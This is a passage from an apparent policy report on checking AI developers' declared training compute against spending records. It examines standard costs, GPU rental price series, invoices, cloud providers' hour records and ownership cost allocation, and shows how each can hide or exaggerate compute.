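Each input to the expected cost is uncertain, and because the inputs are multiplied together, their errors are naturally expressed as factors. If the price has a one-sigma factor of 1.4, the real price lies between the standard price divided by 1.4 and the standard price multiplied by 1.4 about two thirds of the time. For a standard price of $2, that range is $1.43 to $2.80.

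Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If the errors are independent, and each is roughly bell-shaped on the logarithmic scale, the auditor can square the logarithms of the factors, add them and take the square root:

s = √[(ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + …].

About 95% of honest ledgers should then lie within a factor of e^(1.96s) of the expected cost, in either direction.

In an illustrative case, the one-sigma factors are 1.4 for the price, 1.2 for the utilisation, 1.3 for the uplift and 1.3 for allocation (the error in deciding how much of the ledger's spending belongs to the declared run). The squares of their logarithms are 0.113, 0.033, 0.069 and 0.069, so s is 0.533 and the 95% factor is about 2.8. For an expected cost of $17.6 million, the auditor would have to accept anything from $6.2 million to $50 million. The developer that used twice its declared compute has $35.1 million in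 its ledger, which is well within that range.

These factors and the regular shape of the error distributions are invented. For example, with a 25% uplift for overheads, the lower one-sigma limit makes overheads slightly negative, which is impossible. The assumption that the four errors are independent may be even weaker. If they always moved together, the 95% factor would be about 7.7.

Improving the price estimate alone, from a factor of 1.4 to 1.05, only lowers the 95% factor from 2.8 to about 2.3, because the other three errors remain. To get a narrow band, the auditor has to reduce all four. With contract prices (1.05), utilisation measured from chip logs (1.1) and an allocation based on the same logs (1.1), the 95% factor falls to about 1.3. The uplift is no longer needed because the auditor reads the overheads from the records.

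An auditor who makes the estimate more precise by taking the price from the developer's contract and the hours from its logs is no longer using standard costs. If the logs are trustworthy, the auditor can calculate the FLOP without the price. An invoice can still show whether the logs omit some hours, but checking the logs this way requires far more access than a standard price was supposed to require.

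The following table gives the chance that a ledger exceeds the upper limit, using the same invented factors. The developer who used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and declared 9 × 10^24 has a ratio of 1.22.

| True compute divided by declared compute | Standard costs (limit 2.8) | Contract prices and chip logs (limit 1.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 1.22 | 6% | 29% |
| 2 | 25% | Over 99% |
| 3 | 54% | Nearly 100% |

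An auditor using standard costs would miss three quarters of the developers that declared half their compute. Even with contract prices and logs, the auditor would usually miss the developer just above the legal threshold, whose error is also within the Commission's 30% margin.

The auditor can choose a smaller tolerance, but that doesn't reduce the errors. If the auditor using standard costs lowered the limit from 2.8 to 1.5, the check would catch about 70% of the developers that used twice their declared compute, but it would also flag 22% of the honest ones.

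Erben and colleagues suggest a much looser limit for a different comparison, between a developer's hardware-based and architecture-based estimates. They would treat a gap of more than ten times as evidence of non-compliance. This seems too generous. In data on 23 models that they reproduce, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 (± 0.68), and they put the largest normal disagreement at about 2, so even a fivefold gap would be very unusual. They also propose combining the two estimates with a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower one. Estimates of 8 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 would give 9.6 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold, while their ordinary average is exactly 10^25. An auditor could avoid choosing between means by calculating an expected cost for each estimate.

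### Why excess spending is ambiguous

If the ledger exceeds the limit, the developer may have trained more than it declared. It may also have paid a high price, run its chips inefficiently, restarted after failures, or left reserved chips idle. Or it may have spent the money on serving customers with a finished model, or on experiments and evaluations that the law lets it leave out of the total. These other explanations increase the spending in the ledger without adding to the compute the developer has to declare.

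How often an excess means under-declaration depends on how common under-declaration is. If 50 of 1,000 declarations stated half the true compute and the rest were honest, an auditor using standard costs and the limit of 2.8 would flag about 13 of the false declarations and 24 of the honest ones. Nearly two thirds of the flagged declarations would be honest. An excess is therefore a reason to ask questions, and a regulator that treated it as proof would mostly punish honest developers with high costs or inefficient operations.

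Spending that matches the expected cost doesn't prove that the declaration is accurate either. A developer that pays $1 an hour where the standard is $2 can use 2 × 10^25 FLOP and declare half of it, and its ledger will still show the expected $17.6 million. The larger a developer's discount, the more it can understate its compute this way.

Auditors could reduce the ambiguity by requiring the developer to explain the excess in hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a similar procedure for data centres under a treaty. The operator keeps a register of how its chips have been used, inspectors verify the entries, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

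At the standard price, the ledger's $35.1 million buys 14.0 million hours, of which the declared run accounts for 7.0 million. If the developer can document another 5 million hours of serving customers, about 2 million remain, enough for 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Adding this to the declared run gives an upper estimate of about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 2 × 10^25 from spending alone. The new estimate is much more informative, but it still depends on the assumed price and utilisation, and a company just below a threshold might need to explain almost every hour.

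The developer could also label training as something else. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a country that disguises training as inference, the ordinary use of a finished model, by lowering its chips' utilisation from 40% to 20%. This would double the chip-hours, and therefore the bill. An auditor checking costs would see the extra spending, but it would be recorded as customer service, where a large bill is unsurprising.

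### Why a biased rate does not average out

A rough standard whose errors average out over many audits is much less useful for compute than for grants. A grant programme mainly needs its total spending to be about right, so the standard may work well enough even if it makes some recipients look too expensive and others too cheap. With compute, each developer is either above the threshold or below it, and an error in one developer's favour does not correct an error against another.

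Averaging also removes only random errors. Suppose the standard rate is $2 an hour but developers typically pay $3. Every expected cost is then too low by the same factor, and honest developers appear, on average, to have used 1.5 times their declared compute. Other errors may hide this in a single audit, but they largely cancel over 100 audits. With the factors used above, the average ratio of apparent to declared compute would then have a 95% range of roughly 1.35 to 1.67. The authority would become very confident that the industry was under-declaring, even if every declaration were true.

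A standard that is too high causes the opposite mistake, letting under-declared compute pass. Developers will object to a rate that makes them look dishonest, but they have little reason to object to one that makes their spending look low. A price per FLOP also tends to become too high as it ages. Heim and Koessler cite research finding that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubled every 2.1 years. At that pace, a price per FLOP left unchanged for two years would be about 1.9 times the current price, and a developer that declared half its compute would look almost normal.

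Repeated audits of one developer have the same weakness, because a company with an unusually good contract or an unusually inefficient cluster will probably still have it the next year. The authority also cannot find the bias by averaging the price per declared FLOP across the industry, because that would be as circular as relying on one developer's past declarations.

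## Rented hardware: market rates and invoices

When a developer rents chips, the provider also keeps a record of the hours and payments. The auditor still needs a price per hour, and the same chip rents at many prices on the same day. *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026*, a compilation by the consultancy IntuitionLabs (2026), lists July 2026 prices for an hour on an H100. Marketplaces and small cloud companies charged as little as $1.38 to $1.49, while hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, charged up to $11.68 to $12.29 on demand. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7.02 million hours at 40% utilisation, which would cost $9.7 million at the lowest price and $86 million at the highest.

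### Choosing a rate

Much of that range comes from comparing different kinds of rental. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also arranges some rentals, divides the market by contract length. Rentals of under three months are often leftover capacity. Smaller AI companies mostly sign for one to three years, while the big AI labs reserve huge clusters for four or five. Most business is done under contracts of at least six months, at privately negotiated prices. Published prices are mainly for short rentals. Cloud companies tend to leave them unchanged for long periods and then change them abruptly, often after contract prices have moved. In early 2026 on-demand chips had sold out, so hardly anybody could rent at the published price.

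An auditor should therefore look for prices that customers actually paid. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that price for completed rentals from neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) and a median of $3.53 for 36 advertised rates. The two samples cover slightly different periods and services, but the advertised median is 29% higher. An auditor who used it where developers pay the lower price would pass the developer that used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and declared 9 × 10^24, because that developer's spending is only 22% higher than its declaration implies.

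Commercial price services already define their prices about as carefully as a standard rate would require. In late 2026, S&P Global Energy began publishing daily US prices for four NVIDIA chips as of 1:30 p.m. Central Time, with separate figures for on-demand rental and for rental that the provider may interrupt. Neither type of rental resembles a lab's reserved cluster. Compute Desk (2026) comes closer because it builds its indices from verified private deals for reserved capacity in bulk. If the audited developer is one of the largest renters, its own deals may be in such an index. This problem is less serious than the circular price per FLOP described earlier, because an hourly price doesn't depend on the compute the developer declared.

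A more serious worry is that a few suppliers could move the index, which would bias every audit in the same direction. CME Group (2026), which runs derivatives exchanges, planned to launch futures on H100 and B200 rents on 5 October 2026, which would have let companies lock in a price. Campbell, in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*, reported that the contracts would not have regulatory approval by then. According to 聯合新聞網's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, a Taiwanese summary of a Financial Times report, the US regulator has put off trading until early 2027 at the soonest. In August, the regulator had raised the possibility of manipulation in an opaque market where a handful of suppliers control the prices.

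Prices also differ by region. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reported in October 2026 that a company in east China was asking 14.58 yuan, a little over $2, per H100-hour on a five-year lease. This was 3.4% less than a one-year quote in north-west China. The much longer commitment therefore earned only a small discount, though the regional difference may also have affected the price.

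The relevant market rate is the one on the date the contract was signed. SemiAnalysis found that customers in early 2026 were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. A developer that trained a model in October 2025 under a contract from early 2024 might have paid about $2.80 an hour when new customers were paying $1.70. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act used market prices at the start of training. That is reasonable for a legal threshold, but dividing this developer's spending by the $1.70 price would make it look as if the developer had hidden 40% of its compute.

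Once the auditor knows the chip, the contract length and the date, the remaining variation in price is moderate. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* reports that the middle half of H100 contract prices in April 2026 lay between $2.10 and $2.70. If prices are roughly lognormal, this corresponds to a one-sigma factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.4 in the earlier illustration. The smaller factor lowers the 95% limit for the whole check only from 2.8 to 2.4.

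### The price of an H100 since 2023

The table shows SemiAnalysis' contract prices beside its composite index, a weighted average of market prices from many cloud companies and SemiAnalysis' contract surveys. The contract column appears to cover one-year terms, since its midpoints for October 2025 and March 2026 match the one-year prices SemiAnalysis gives elsewhere.

| Period | Contract prices, middle half | Composite index |
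|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | – |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $2.50–3.10 | $5.78 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $3.60 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | – |

The midpoint of the contract prices fell from $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, then rose 38% in five months while the composite barely moved. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand from AI agents and from image and video generation, and to expensive memory chips, which raised the price of new servers so much that some operators delayed buying them.

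The consultancy BCG reports a steeper fall, from a peak of around $8 in early 2024 to $1.96 in late 2025, followed by a rise to $2.64 in April 2026. Its peak is nearly three times SemiAnalysis' contract midpoint for the same quarter. An auditor checking a training run from that time could therefore use published prices to support an expected cost of either $20 million or $56 million per 10^25 FLOP.

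Accounts of the rest of 2026 conflict even when they share a source. In October the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published rental figures from the price-data company Ornn. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H100 rents had risen 35% since January, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, puts the rise at 54%. The iXBT article may misstate the figures, because its smallest and largest rises, 9% and 143%, are the amounts by which Asianet Newsable says rents exceeded the level expected if chips lost value evenly over six years.

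The sources also disagree about whether prices rose or fell. According to the iXBT article, the H100's rental price fell to about 23% below its January level at one point in the first quarter of 2026. SemiAnalysis' contract prices rose by about a third between January and March. Both could be right, because short rentals and year-long contracts are different products. But an authority setting a standard rate would have to name one price series in advance and keep to it, or auditors could choose whichever supported their suspicions.

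### Old prices and new chips

Standard costs come from past data, and even a year-old rate can be badly wrong. Suppose an auditor in the first quarter of 2025 used the contract midpoint from a year earlier, $2.80. Before any uplift, the expected cost of 10^25 FLOP would have been $19.7 million, but a developer paying the current midpoint of $1.95 would have spent $13.7 million. That developer could have used 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP and declared 10^25, and its spending would have nearly matched the expected cost.

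A year later, using an outdated rate would have caused the opposite error. The midpoint rose from $1.95 in the second quarter of 2025 to $2.40 by April 2026. An auditor using the old rate would have expected $13.7 million from a developer that honestly spent $16.8 million, and would have concluded that the developer had used 1.23 × 10^25 FLOP. This error is as large as the understatement by the developer just above the EU threshold, so the auditor could not have distinguished that developer from the honest one.

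Adjusting an old rental price for the long-run fall in the cost of computing can make it less accurate. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that computation per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, which means computation gets about 1.39 times cheaper each year. Dividing the old price of $1.95 by 1.39 gives $1.40 for the spring of 2026, when the real price was $2.40, so the unadjusted price was much closer. The long-run estimate includes the gains from replacing old chips with better ones, but the rent of a particular chip depends on supply and demand while people still want it. From early 2023 to April 2026, the H100 became only about 1.08 times cheaper to rent each year.

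The price per FLOP falls when developers move to a new generation of chips, but not by a predictable amount. Tunguz, an investor using Ornn's data, found that the rent of a B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. The difference between its rent and that of the older H200 grew from $0.28 to $1.80, which implies that the H200 rose from $2.03 to $3.15. If a B200 does 2.25 times as much arithmetic per hour as an H200 (the real ratio depends on the number format and utilisation), a FLOP on the H200 cost 2.0 times as much as one on the B200 at the earlier prices and 1.4 times as much at the later ones.

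An auditor who used the H200 price per FLOP would have set the expected cost of a B200 run far too high. At the March prices, a developer with B200s could have used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, declared half of it, and still spent no more than the auditor expected. A fixed conversion between the two chips would not have solved the problem, because the correct conversion changed within six weeks.

A standard rate should apply to a single model of chip, because the median price of a group depends on which models are in it. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) reports that the median on-demand price of the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Each median covers whatever was on offer that month, so the arrival of an expensive new model can raise it even if every existing price stays the same.

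### What an invoice proves

An invoice from a cloud company is good evidence that the developer bought access to certain hardware for a certain period, but the developer may not have used all of it, or may have used it for something other than training.

The five-year offer in China was for 128 servers at 84,000 yuan each per month, though the customer had not yet signed when Shanghai Metals Market described it. Dividing a server's monthly charge by its eight chips and the 720 hours in a 30-day month gives the hourly price of 14.58 yuan per chip. If the chips worked for only half of those hours, each working hour would cost twice as much, but the total monthly bill would still be 10.75 million yuan because the rate is fixed.

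At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy all 1,024 chips for about nine and a half months. Five years of continuous training would amount to 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. An auditor with a complete set of invoices could establish that the customer had enough computing capacity to pass the EU's threshold several times, but not whether it did so.

Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer must pay for the capacity it reserves even if it doesn't use it. AI companies have good reasons to reserve too much because, as BCG points out, a lab that reserves too little may be unable to train its next model or serve new customers. BCG also cites a finding that some enterprise customers use as little as 5% of the GPU clusters they rent or own. At that rate, spending would overstate computation twentyfold, though BCG thinks leading AI labs use much more of their clusters.

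The developer may also have sublet some of the chips, as SemiAnalysis has heard of customers doing with parts of their clusters. The developer's invoices would include the sublet hours, while the income from them might be in a different account. An auditor who added up only the payments made during a training run would also miss any money paid before it began. SemiAnalysis' contract prices, for example, assume that customers pay 25% in advance.

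The price on an invoice may cover much more than chips. BCG notes that the costs of networking, storage, ordinary processors, software and support are often hard to see. According to SemiAnalysis, AI labs choose much of the cluster's design in the largest deals, including its storage and network. Two labs renting the same chip may therefore be buying quite different systems. If the hourly price already includes the network, the auditor must not add an uplift for it. If the invoice lists storage separately, the auditor can compare only the charge for the chips.

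Discounts distort the comparison even when the systems are identical. IntuitionLabs lists Google's on-demand price for a server with eight H100s as $88.49 an hour, or about $11.06 per chip. That is roughly four times the price of completed neocloud rentals three months later. Carmen Li, chief executive of the price-data company Silicon Data, says in CME Group's announcement that two companies could pay "wildly different prices" for the same capacity. She has an interest in saying so because she sells benchmarks, but the published figures support her.

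Cloud credits, which customers spend instead of cash, make payments an even weaker guide to compute. Suppose a cloud company gives a start-up $60 million in credits. At $11.06 an hour, the credits buy 5.4 million H100-hours, enough for 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. At $2.74 an hour, they buy 21.9 million hours, enough for 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The first total is below the EU threshold and the second is far above it, but the start-up's bank statements would show no payment in either case. The auditor therefore needs the charges before credits were applied and the hourly price the cloud company used.

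A cloud company can also supply compute in return for shares. The amount in the developer's accounts then depends on how the shares were valued, which is uncertain if they don't trade publicly. Suppose the accountants valued them at $30 million, and an investor soon afterwards paid a price that implied they were worth $60 million. An auditor who converted the second figure into chip-hours would get twice as many as from the first, although the chips had done the same work. A cloud company that owns shares in the developer might also charge it less, and an average market price would not reflect that discount.

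In most of these cases, an auditor can solve the problem by counting hours instead of dollars. The cloud company already has to count the hours to bill the customer.

### The cloud company's records

Heim and colleagues' *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on cloud companies as intermediaries in AI regulation, is the starting point for proposals to use these records. It lists what a cloud company can observe about its customers' work and has a section on how to account for their compute.

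Erben and colleagues draw on that paper and propose that cloud companies report both what kind of work a customer did and how much. A customer that had tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for long enough probably carried out a large training run. Cloud companies can estimate the amount of work from the hardware and an assumed utilisation, or from data on the traffic between chips. Either method gives only an upper limit on the size of a training run, because the customer may have used some of the compute for other work.

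A developer could also divide its training between several cloud companies, so that no single company's records show the whole run. Some developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider or work very closely with it, so the provider's records may not be independent. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments or would have to enforce its law abroad. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary arrangement, in which developers ask their cloud companies for records as proof of compliance. This would help honest developers show that they had complied, but a dishonest one could present one supplier's records and withhold another's.

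*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a more detailed procedure called a compute provisioning audit. Avellar and Grunewald designed it for US export controls, in case the government limits how much computation foreign cloud companies may sell to certain customers. As of July 2026, those controls did not directly regulate access to cloud computing.

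The cloud company first collects its records of which chips it allocated to each customer, its bills, and any measurements of utilisation or electricity use. It calculates each customer's FLOP with the hardware-based formula, then adds up all the customer's jobs and compares the result with the total accelerator-hours it billed. Twice a year, it sends the totals and supporting records to the government or an accredited auditor. Avellar and Grunewald rate the procedure as moderately effective and relatively invasive, and suggest limiting it to customers above some number of hours in places with a high risk of misuse.

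Comparing the FLOP total with billed hours is useful when the total comes from separate records of activity. If those records omit a job, for example, the customer will have paid for hours that match no recorded job. But where the cloud company cannot measure utilisation, Avellar and Grunewald would let it calculate FLOP from the billed hours and a default utilisation. The billed hours cannot verify that total because it was calculated from them.

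Assuming a default utilisation also leaves the compute uncertain by up to a factor of three, because utilisation usually ranges from 20% to 60%. Electricity use can help show whether the chips were busy, but the auditor still needs the developer's log of tokens and times to find out how much training the chips did.

The lab using rented chips may not be the customer named on the account. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers often rent capacity from neoclouds and resell it to AI labs, because lenders give a neocloud better terms when its customer is a large, safe company. The neocloud's customer is then the hyperscaler, so an auditor who asked the neocloud for the lab's records might find nothing. An auditor who added the neocloud's records to the hyperscaler's would count the same hours twice. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud,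 mainly to catch customers who split their work between suppliers. Such a system could also trace resold capacity if it recorded the final user.

### Comparing hours with money

The auditor can use the developer's ledger to identify its cloud suppliers, then request billed hours from each. A developer that splits a run between three suppliers normally has to pay all three, so all three should appear in the ledger. Free credits and compute exchanged for shares may not appear among the payments, and the auditor would have to look for them in investment agreements.

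The auditor can then use the standard price to check for missing hours. Suppose the ledger shows $16.8 million for H100s on a one-year contract from April 2026, and the supplier reports 7 million hours. The price is $2.40 an hour, in the middle of the market range. If the developer had produced records for only 4 million hours, the price would be $4.20, and the auditor would ask what else the money had bought. The check would still miss a small omission. At $2.70 an hour, the top of the range, $16.8 million buys 6.2 million hours, so the developer could leave out 0.8 million without attracting attention. At 40% utilisation, those hours amount to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

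Once the hours are established, the auditor can calculate the compute from the chips' peak performance and utilisation, without a price or an uplift. Errors can still come from the utilisation and from deciding which hours belong to the declared run. With the earlier illustrative factors for these, 1.2 and 1.3, the 95% limit falls from 2.8 to about 1.9. This is enough to catch most developers that declare half their compute, though not one just above the threshold. A cost check therefore works best on rented chips, but largely because another company has counted the hours. When a developer owns its chips, nobody outside the developer counts them.

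## Clusters the developer owns

A developer that trains a model on its own chips receives no invoice for the run. Its ledger shows a hardware purchase, perhaps from two years earlier, monthly electricity bills, and the salaries of the people who run the data centre. None of these amounts is specific to one model. The purchase price is especially misleading because the developer will use the chips for much more than one run. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, by Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the hardware behind OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, while the final training run accounted for about $40 million of hardware and electricity. An auditor checking the developer's declaration therefore has to calculate an hourly price for the chips, since the developer never paid one.

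### What an hour costs the owner

*A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (2025) defines this price as the total cost of ownership over a period, divided by the GPU-hours that the cluster delivered to its users. For a single year,

cost per accelerator-hour = (hardware + energy + staff + facility) / hours in use.

The hardware term is one year's share of the purchase price, so it depends on the useful life the company assumes.

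*Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026) provides enough inputs for a worked example. An eight-GPU server costs $285,000, networking and storage add 18%, and the owner pays this off over five years at 9.33% interest. Operations cost 3.5% of the capital each year. Hosting costs $150 per kilowatt per month, plus 10%, for a server rated at 10.2 kW. The paper prices electricity separately. In the table, the server draws 75% of its rated power while in use, cooling and power distribution add 14%, and a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents, the US average that Epoch AI uses.

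| Item | Annual cost of one server |
|---|---|
| Hardware, with interest | $87,200 |
| Operations | $11,800 |
| Hosting | $20,200 |
| Electricity | $4,500 |
| Total | about $124,000 |

If the eight chips are in use for 70% of the year, they provide about 49,000 chip-hours at $2.52 each. Epoch AI's earlier data-centre model, which assumed H100 servers, gives a similar result. Its annual cost of $10.8 million per megawatt comes to about $2.25 per chip-hour for the same server and 70% use.

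The interest may not appear in the ledger. If a company bought its servers with shareholders' money, an economist would count the return that money could have earned elsewhere as a cost, but the company's accountants record only the hardware's loss of value. With that loss spread evenly over five years, the hardware costs $67,300 a year instead of $87,200, and the hourly cost falls to $2.11. An auditor comparing the result with a ledger should count interest only if the company paid it.

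Published ownership costs vary partly because they include different things. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) gives $0.78 an hour for a cheaper GPU. Its formula covers the purchase price, electricity and maintenance, but not interest or the building, and assumes the chip runs every hour of the year. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) gives a five-year cost of $1.013 million for eight of NVIDIA's newer B300 chips, which is $2.89 per chip-hour if they run constantly and $4.13 if they are in use 70% of the time.

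The hours in use can change the answer more than most of the prices do. In *Who Pays for Thinking?*, the cost before electricity ranges from $1.90 an hour when the chips are busy 90% of the time to $3.40 at 50%. The paper calls this percentage utilisation, but it differs from the share of peak performance that a busy chip achieves. The developer keeps the record of these hours, which is a serious problem for the auditor.

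Suppose a developer owns 4,000 H100s, which cost $60 million a year in total (invented figures, in line with the table). The chips are available for 35.0 million hours and in use for 24.5 million, so each hour of use costs $2.45. Seven million of those hours went into a training run of 10^25 FLOP. If the developer deletes that run from its records, the same $60 million is spread over 17.5 million hours, and the hourly cost rises to $3.43. The missing run looks exactly like idle time, and the cluster seems to have been busy half the time, which is rather low but believable.

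### Why cloud prices come out twice as high

Cottier and colleagues couldn't see the developers' accounts, so they estimated the cost of training from public prices. They begin with the price of a chip and add the rest of the server and the network. They then assume that the hardware loses value at the rate at which new chips offer more computation per dollar, about 28% in the first year. A training run is charged for the value its chips lose during the hours it occupies them:

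hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start of training × chip-hours / 8,760 × 0.32.

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.32 is the continuous annual rate of loss. Electricity is an additional cost, calculated from the hours, the hardware's rated power, the share of that power it typically draws, the data centre's overhead and the local price.

With the paper's own allowance for networking, the hardware cost of the $285,000 server is $1.61 per chip-hour if training starts when the server is new, and $1.17 if it starts a year later. A run of 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation takes 7.02 million chip-hours, so its hardware cost is $11.3 million in the first case and $8.2 million in the second. Electricity adds about $0.6 million in either case.

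Cottier and colleagues also estimate cost by multiplying the chip-hours by a cloud rental price. They normally use the price for a three-year commitment, because quotes they requested from cloud companies suggested that real deals could be much cheaper than the published rates. The results are still about twice as high on average as those from the hardware method. They recommend the hardware method for the largest models, whose developers usually own their chips or have private rental agreements.

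The cloud company's profit is probably only part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), an earlier version of this research, treats cloud prices as an upper bound because they include that profit. But the 2024 formula also leaves out the building, its staff, maintenance and interest, all of which an owner may pay. It charges a run only for the hours it uses, so it omits the cost of idle chips. With these costs included, the server in the table comes to between $2.11 and $2.52 an hour, compared with $1.70 under the formula when the server is new. An auditor who halved the cloud price would therefore tend to underestimate the costs in an owner's ledger.

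The ratio of rental price to ownership cost can also differ from two, depending on the contract. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses Amazon's July 2026 on-demand price of $55.04 an hour for eight H100s, or $6.88 per chip, which is 2.7 times the full ownership cost of $2.52. The completed neocloud rentals in October, at $2.74, were 9% above that cost.

A factor of two is still enough to make a test with one standard rate unreliable. An owner whose costs are half the standard rate, like a renter with a 50% discount, can declare only half the compute it uses and still spend what the auditor expects. With the tolerance of 2.8 from the earlier illustration, this owner could use up to 5.6 times its declared compute without the auditor noticing.

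A standard rate taken from owners' costs would instead make an honest renter appear to have used twice its declared compute, and about a quarter of honest renters would exceed the tolerance. Setting the rate between owners' and renters' costs doesn't help much. At the geometric mean, honest owners would appear to have used 0.7 times their declared compute and honest renters 1.4 times. Both errors are larger than the 22% gap for the developer just above the EU threshold.

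The authority therefore needs separate rates for owners and renters, although some developers fit neither description. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long-term cloud contracts. Anthropic leases Google-designed chips from the chip company Broadcom for five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A lease that long covers much of the hardware's life, so even though the developer doesn't own the chips, the price may be closer to an ownership cost than to a cloud rate.

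Epoch AI has since added some of the missing costs. Its *Estimation*, which describes how it values GPU clusters, keeps the 2024 allowances for servers and networking but takes 15% off the total because large buyers often negotiate discounts. Epoch AI's 2026 model of a one-gigawatt data centre also includes the building, land, staff, taxes and the cost of capital. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, by Amelia Michael and Ben Cottier, estimates that such a site costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership, so an owner's hourly cost depends mostly on what it paid for them and only slightly on electricity and wages. An auditor can check the price of the servers against a purchase contract.

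### Dividing one cluster among several uses

A developer may use the same chips to train a model in March, run experiments in April and serve customers for the rest of the year. To work out what one run cost, it needs an allocation key, a rule for dividing the cluster's total cost among these uses. Accountants can defend several such rules.

Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale tells outsiders little about how it uses its compute. According to Tom's Hardware, the company describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion went to serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. A run costing $17.6 million would be 0.3% of that $5.93 billion. Much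 of this compute is rented or leased, but dividing its cost presents the same difficulty as dividing the cost of an owned cluster.

Counting idle hours can by itself raise a cost fourfold. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) prices four GPUs in a shared cluster at $16 an hour. It calculates a cost of $2,560 for a programmer's 160-hour working month and $10,752 for having the same GPUs day and night for four weeks.

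In the invented cluster of 4,000 chips, the training run used 7.0 million of the 24.5 million hours in use, experiments used 5.5 million and customers used 12.0 million. Suppose the company set aside 1,000 chips for the training team all year, and that a chip draws 1 kW during the run, 0.8 kW during experiments and 0.6 kW when serving customers. Leaving aside the electricity that idle chips use, four keys give four different costs for the same run. The last column shows what an auditor would infer by dividing each cost by $2.45 an hour and assuming 40% utilisation.

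| Allocation key | Run's share | Cost of the run | Implied compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours in use | 28.6% | $17.1 million | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Hours available | 20.0% | $12.0 million | 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Chips set aside | 25.0% | $15.0 million | 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Electricity used | 37.6% | $22.6 million | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

The first two keys differ only in how they treat the cost of idle time. Dividing by hours in use spreads that cost across all jobs, while dividing by hours available keeps it separate. If the company bought the chips for the training run and had no other work for them at first, the idle cost should arguably be charged to the run. If the company keeps chips free to serve customers on busy evenings, the cost belongs to that service. The developer will know which explanation makes its training run look smaller, and could give that one for that reason.

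A tenant can also change the cost. SpaceX, which owns the Colossus clusters, says in its share-sale filing that owning the infrastructure lets it train models at lower cost. The newsletter theinnovationattorney notes that the filing gives no utilization rate for the company's gigawatt of compute, and infers that much of it stood idle before Anthropic agreed to rent capacity there. If SpaceX spreads idle costs over its own jobs, the cost of each of its training hours falls when Anthropic starts renting, even though the chips do the same work.

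An auditor can correct for the key by using a matching hourly rate. Under the second key, the rate is $1.71 ($60 million divided by 35.0 million hours), so $12.0 million again implies 7.0 million hours. But this test is circular, because the company calculated the $12.0 million from the 7.0 million hours.

An auditor is safer starting from the cluster's total cost, which the developer can't reduce by relabelling a job, and making the developer account for every available hour. In this example, 10.5 million hours are idle. At 40% utilisation, those hours are enough for 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so an ordinary amount of idle time could hide an undeclared run above the EU threshold.

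### Chips designed in-house

Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, for its own work and for cloud customers. When Cottier and colleagues wrote their 2024 paper, nobody could buy a TPU, so they had no purchase price to depreciate and made two estimates of its cost. The low estimate starts from the cost of an NVIDIA H100's components and manufacturing and adjusts for differences in performance and date. It leaves out research and development, Google's smaller production volumes and the extra cost of designing the chips with Broadcom. The high estimate is the price of a GPU with equivalent performance, which includes NVIDIA's markup.

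For a TPU v4, the two estimates are $2,203 and $12,119. Cottier and colleagues use their geometric mean, $5,176, and arrive at roughly $5,000 for each of the four TPU generations they cover. This is a sensible way to choose between two distant bounds, but it isn't a measurement. They consider their TPU prices accurate only to within a factor of four, compared with a factor of two for GPUs.

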